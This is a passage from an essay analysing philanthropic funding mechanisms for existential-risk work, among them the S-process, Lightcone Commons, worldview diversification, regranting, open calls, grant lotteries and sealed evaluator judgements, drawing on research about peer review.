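In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, opened a version of the S-process to other funders. Lightcone's head expected the new platform's first round to distribute $15–25 million from funders including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, with about $2 million each from two specialist funds (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Applications closed in August, and Lightcone had decided the grants by mid-November. On top of their grants, funders normally pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed.

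Funders can rank projects themselves or rank evaluators and follow their advice. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. In the example above, the first funder would pay two thirds of B's first million and all of A's first million, then give its remaining $333,000 or so to A. The second funder would pay the other third of B's first million and spend its remaining $667,000 on B. A would receive $1.33 million and B $1.67 million.

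This split is fairer if both funders value B, but the first funder could still avoid paying its share by pretending not to care about B. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system only in ways that would be obvious to others. He has an interest in its success, since he joined the first round as an evaluator and evaluators earn the 2% fee. His argument is plausible for a small group whose members deal with one another every three months, but it may be weaker once hundreds of newly rich donors take part.

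The fee also gives evaluators an incentive to attract money, since one who attracts $5 million earns $100,000. This encourages accuracy if funders can recognise it. But nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the risk of extinction, so funders may end up rewarding evaluators who share their existing opinions.

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons don't have to look at every application, so a nuclear specialist can spend her time on nuclear projects. But a project that fits nobody's speciality could get little attention. A screening team reads every application first, which makes this less likely but doesn't give such a project an advocate.

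### Worldview diversification

Evaluators may disagree because they have different values, and more evidence won't settle that. To deal with this, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, proposed in his 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification* that the foundation put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, even if one of them looks best on a simple calculation. By "worldview" he means a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as giving that puts people alive today, future generations or animals first.

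Karnofsky argued that returns diminish within each worldview. The last dollar of an enormous AI budget might achieve little, while the first dollar for a neglected animal-welfare programme achieves a lot. Running several programmes also teaches staff about fields that may turn out to matter more. He also argued on ethical grounds that people with different worldviews might agree to share the money if they had to decide before knowing which of them would control it.

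In 2018, Open Philanthropy said it would probably give at least half of its available capital to work for the long-term future, and about a tenth to straightforward charities such as those recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. In 2021 it divided its work between two chief executives, one for the long-term future and one for global health and wellbeing. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since given a growing share of its money to AI safety.

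Within global health and wellbeing, staff can compare very different grants in one unit of benefit. According to a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, reprinted in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the programme's standard would allow it to spend $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing an American shipping law ten years early. Comparing that benefit with a lower risk of extinction requires judging how much future generations count, which the division into worldviews was meant to avoid.

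Fixed budget shares depend on how the foundation groups worldviews. If present people, future people and animals each get an equal share, future people get a third of the budget. If the foundation combines present people and animals as "near-term" work, future people get half, even though no fact about the world has changed. This is partition dependence among moral theories. Basing each worldview's share on its plausibility helps only if the grouping doesn't influence whoever judges plausibility.

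Fixed shares can also leave better grants unfunded if a foundation treats each cause as belonging to only one worldview. Suppose the near-term budget pays $10,000 for each life it saves, and a pandemic grant would save lives among people now alive for $5,000 each. If the foundation funds pandemic work only from the other budget, and that budget has run out, the grant gets nothing. The near-term programme then fails by its own standards, because it passes up a grant that would save twice as many lives per dollar.

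A subtler loss arises when opportunities vary from year to year. Suppose an extra $1 million would do 10 units of good in the long-term programme this year and 2 next year, but 2 in the near-term programme this year and 10 next year. The two programmes' units needn't be comparable. If the near-term programme lends the long-term programme $1 million this year and gets it back next year, each gains 10 of its own units and loses 2. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere showed more generally that setting a yearly sum for each cause implies inconsistent trade-offs between causes, so some reallocation could make every cause better off. He conceded that finding such a reallocation would take much more work on comparing causes.

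Open Philanthropy partly addressed this in its 2018 plan, which called for sometimes giving up a modest, ordinary benefit under one worldview when another had an unusually large opportunity. The S-process is more flexible. In 2025, SFF expected its freedom and fairness panels to direct $2–4 million each, but after Tallinn and the evaluators had stated their valuations, the freedom panel ended up with $14.0 million and the fairness panel with $1.8 million. This let money go to the opportunities Tallinn preferred, but it gave the fairness panel no protection from his preferences.

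### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives several people small budgets that they can spend without waiting for a committee. This is meant to find projects that a central staff would miss or reach too late. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its version "speculation grants". Its regrantors also screen applicants for the main round, who are guaranteed consideration only if they win a speculation grant.

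The 2025 results allow a rough comparison between the regrantors and the panels. Regrantors had already paid about $6.7 million to organisations that the panels later recommended, and all but $0.59 million of this was within the amounts the panels recommended. One of the largest disagreements was over the Secure AI Project, which had received $520,000 when the panels recommended only $383,000. The apparent overall agreement is weak evidence that the regrantors judged well, because their early grants may have influenced the panels and the figures leave out organisations that the panels turned down.

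The number of regrantors behind a project can overstate how broadly it is supported. Manifund, a website for such grants, lists $115,000 from four regrantors for Apart Research, which trains people in AI safety, but one of them gave $100,000 of it. Separate schemes may also depend on the same people. Habryka explains in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that SFF's regrantors could use their existing balances to support applicants to Lightspeed, a separate programme. This gave applicants another way to get the same money but added few new people to judge their proposals.

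Lightcone Commons replenishes a regrantor's budget if the main round later funds a project they chose. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next main round allocates to it goes back into the regrantor's budget. This lets a small budget support many projects in succession. It rewards finding good projects early, but also guessing what the evaluators will like. A regrantor with $100,000 expects to recover $90,000 from projects with a 90% chance of later approval, but only $30,000 from unusual ones with a 30% chance. Unless funders top up the budgets of regrantors who support unusual projects, the scheme will gradually move money to those who agree with the evaluators.

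Research on scientists offers some support for giving capable people more freedom. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years at a time and tolerates early failure. They compared these investigators with similarly distinguished scientists who mostly relied on government grants for specific projects. The Howard Hughes investigators produced almost twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations, but also about 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but the study was not randomized.

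That trade is good when a failed project only wastes money, but worse when a failure could spread dangerous information. A funder might therefore let regrantors fund theory and field-building at their own discretion but require a second opinion on experiments with pathogens.

### Open calls

An open call can draw proposals from researchers who assumed nobody would fund neglected work. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first call and funded 12 of them with $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The number of applications suggests that there are people who want to do nuclear work, though it doesn't show how many of the applications were good.

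Applicants do much of the work in an open call. If those 500 applications took five working days each, and a day of an applicant's time is worth $400, the time spent on them was worth about $1 million, almost a fifth of what the consortium gave away. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a one-year fellowship that attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they lose more research time than the fellowship funds. Danielle Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals for one round of medical grants, of which about 21% succeeded.

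A call for proposals can also attract more than its staff can judge. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small programme run by a blogger received 654 applications and made 42 grants. He refused some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, and others for lack of money. In such a call, familiar proposals have an advantage because they take less time to understand.

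Short first applications reduce the work of applying. Lightcone Commons requires only four sections and imports applications that people have already sent to several other funders. Funders can also pay the finalists. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each to develop their projects for six months before they compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman objects that the programme resembles a start-up accelerator and that its topics favour industry. Paying the finalists wouldn't address his objection to the topics.

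Publishing a list of topics can direct applicants towards neglected work, as Open Philanthropy tried to do with its 21 areas of technical AI safety. The economist Kyle Myers (2020) found that similar calls from the US National Institutes of Health had to offer scientists a great deal of money to change direction even slightly, though the calls also attracted more productive scientists, which may have offset the extra cost. A small grant is therefore unlikely to move an AI researcher into nuclear strategy. The funder may also misjudge which topics are neglected, and if many people follow the list at once, those topics may become overcrowded. Reserving part of the budget for proposals outside the list would let applicants correct the funder's mistakes.

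### Partial lotteries

Reviewers often have to choose between proposals they can't reliably rank. In a partial lottery, they reject the poor proposals, fund any outstanding ones and draw lots among the rest. The draw can't favour a familiar subject or a famous applicant, and nobody risks their reputation by picking an unusual proposal.

Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) studied 2,705 Australian medical proposals to see how much luck already affected funding. They repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores and checked which proposals would have been funded each time. Only 9% were always funded and 61% never were. The remaining 29% depended on chance, including most of the proposals that had won money. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application.

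Peer review still has some predictive value. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 grants from the same agency and found that a score one standard deviation worse predicted 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. But when Ferric Fang and colleagues (2016) looked only at funded grants ranked in the top fifth, the scores barely distinguished more productive projects from less productive ones. These results support using a lottery to choose among proposals of similar quality, but they are evidence against using one for all proposals.

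The case for drawing lots depends on how much further review would improve the choice. Suppose a funder has $1 million left for ten of 20 similar proposals. If further review would produce a set that does 5% more good than a random ten, the review is worth at most about $50,000 in staff and applicants' time. If the best proposals might do a hundred times as much good as the typical one, and reviewers have some ability to spot them, careful review is worth far more. Many people believe existential-risk projects vary this much. Funders should keep projects that might do serious harm out of the draw.

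New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its exploratory grants since 2013. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants and received 126 replies. For these grants, 63% found random selection acceptable and 25% did not, but only 40% accepted it for other kinds of grant. Most said that the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. The lottery therefore mainly saves reviewers' time, unless the funder also shortens the application form.

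A lottery would also let existential-risk funders see what their grants achieved, because winners and losers in the draw differ only by chance. Comparing the two groups a few years later could show whether the grants helped people stay in the field, finish their projects or find other money, though it wouldn't measure how much the risk of extinction fell.

### A second funder

An independent second funder is a simple remedy for one funder's mistaken refusal, although it also gives bad projects another chance. In biomedical science, which has many funders, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared scientists whose proposals fell just above or just below the cutoff for grants from the National Institutes of Health. Winning a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more paper in the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many of those who narrowly lost found other support.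 If so, one agency's mistakes did little damage to a researcher's output. A researcher whose subject interests only one foundation can't recover from a refusal so easily.

A second funder is also useful when the first limits what it will support for reasons unrelated to evidence. Open Philanthropy made its recommendations mainly to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A comment on the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* advised applicants to distinguish what Open Philanthropy's staff thought cost-effective from what Good Ventures would pay for. A funder with other donors could support good projects that Good Ventures would not.

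SFF tries to attract second funders with matching pledges, which made up about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in 2025. Each organisation chose how much Tallinn would add to every outside dollar. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. Organisations that chose a match got a boost in their evaluations. The money they raise makes them less dependent on Tallinn, but donors who give because of the match aren't judging independently. The scheme also favours organisations good at fundraising. Lightcone Commons has dropped the automatic boost and lets evaluators decide whether a match makes a grant more effective.

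Pooling money can reduce the number of independent judgements. Britain's Alignment Project, for example, has several partners and £27 million, and chose 60 projects in its first cohort, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its partners increase the money available for AI alignment, but they don't each review the applicants it rejects. Lightcone Commons brought Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, into one round. They can still decide separately, but they have access to the same applications and many of the same evaluations.

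### Sealed judgements and shared plans

Funders can keep judgements independent by having evaluators write them down before seeing anyone else's. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments at a university, in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research proposals. The evaluators then saw scores that the researchers had varied and attributed to other reviewers, and could revise their own. They lowered their scores after seeing harsher ones by more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Harsher scores also led them to look harder for weaknesses.

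This is close to the test for copying proposed earlier. It shows that experienced evaluators do move towards one another's scores, and that sharing scores can make a group more cautious. The study didn't track which projects succeeded, so the evaluators may have been right to look for flaws. But a funder who wants a few ambitious successes would lose some of them if low scores counted for more than high ones.

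Discussion can also create false confidence. Pier and colleagues (2017) formed four panels of experienced reviewers to assess the same applications. After discussion, reviewers within each panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another, which a foundation with only one panel could not have seen.

Complete secrecy also causes problems. Two funders who can't see each other's plans may both pay for B, as in the first example, or neither may fund a good project because each expects the other to. Secrecy can also keep evaluators from sharing facts the others need, such as an applicant having misreported the results of a previous grant.

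Sharing information in stages removes most of this conflict. Evaluators could share facts about an applicant from the start, keep their valuations sealed until everyone has submitted one, and then discuss their reasons and revise. Funders could compare spending plans last. In the worked example, the first funder only needed to know that B already had $1 million, not what anyone else thought of B. Keeping the original valuations on record would show how much the discussion had changed them.

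SFF's evaluators already state valuations and then adjust them through discussion. On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. This helps them expose strategic behaviour and learn from specialists, but a newcomer who sees several respected evaluators rank a project highly may never form her own view. The final stage is well suited to preventing funding gaps because funders can respond when one of them changes its allocation, and the round closes only when all of them approve. Funders who then fail to pay within two months can't take part again.

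Lightcone Commons plans a funding round every three months, so it could test sealed rankings. It could hide evaluators' rankings for a random half of the applications until a deadline and show the rankings for the other half as usual. If evaluators disagreed more about the hidden half, and more unusual projects in that half received money, that would show that visible rankings had been making evaluators conform. Checking whether those unusual projects were any good would take several more years.
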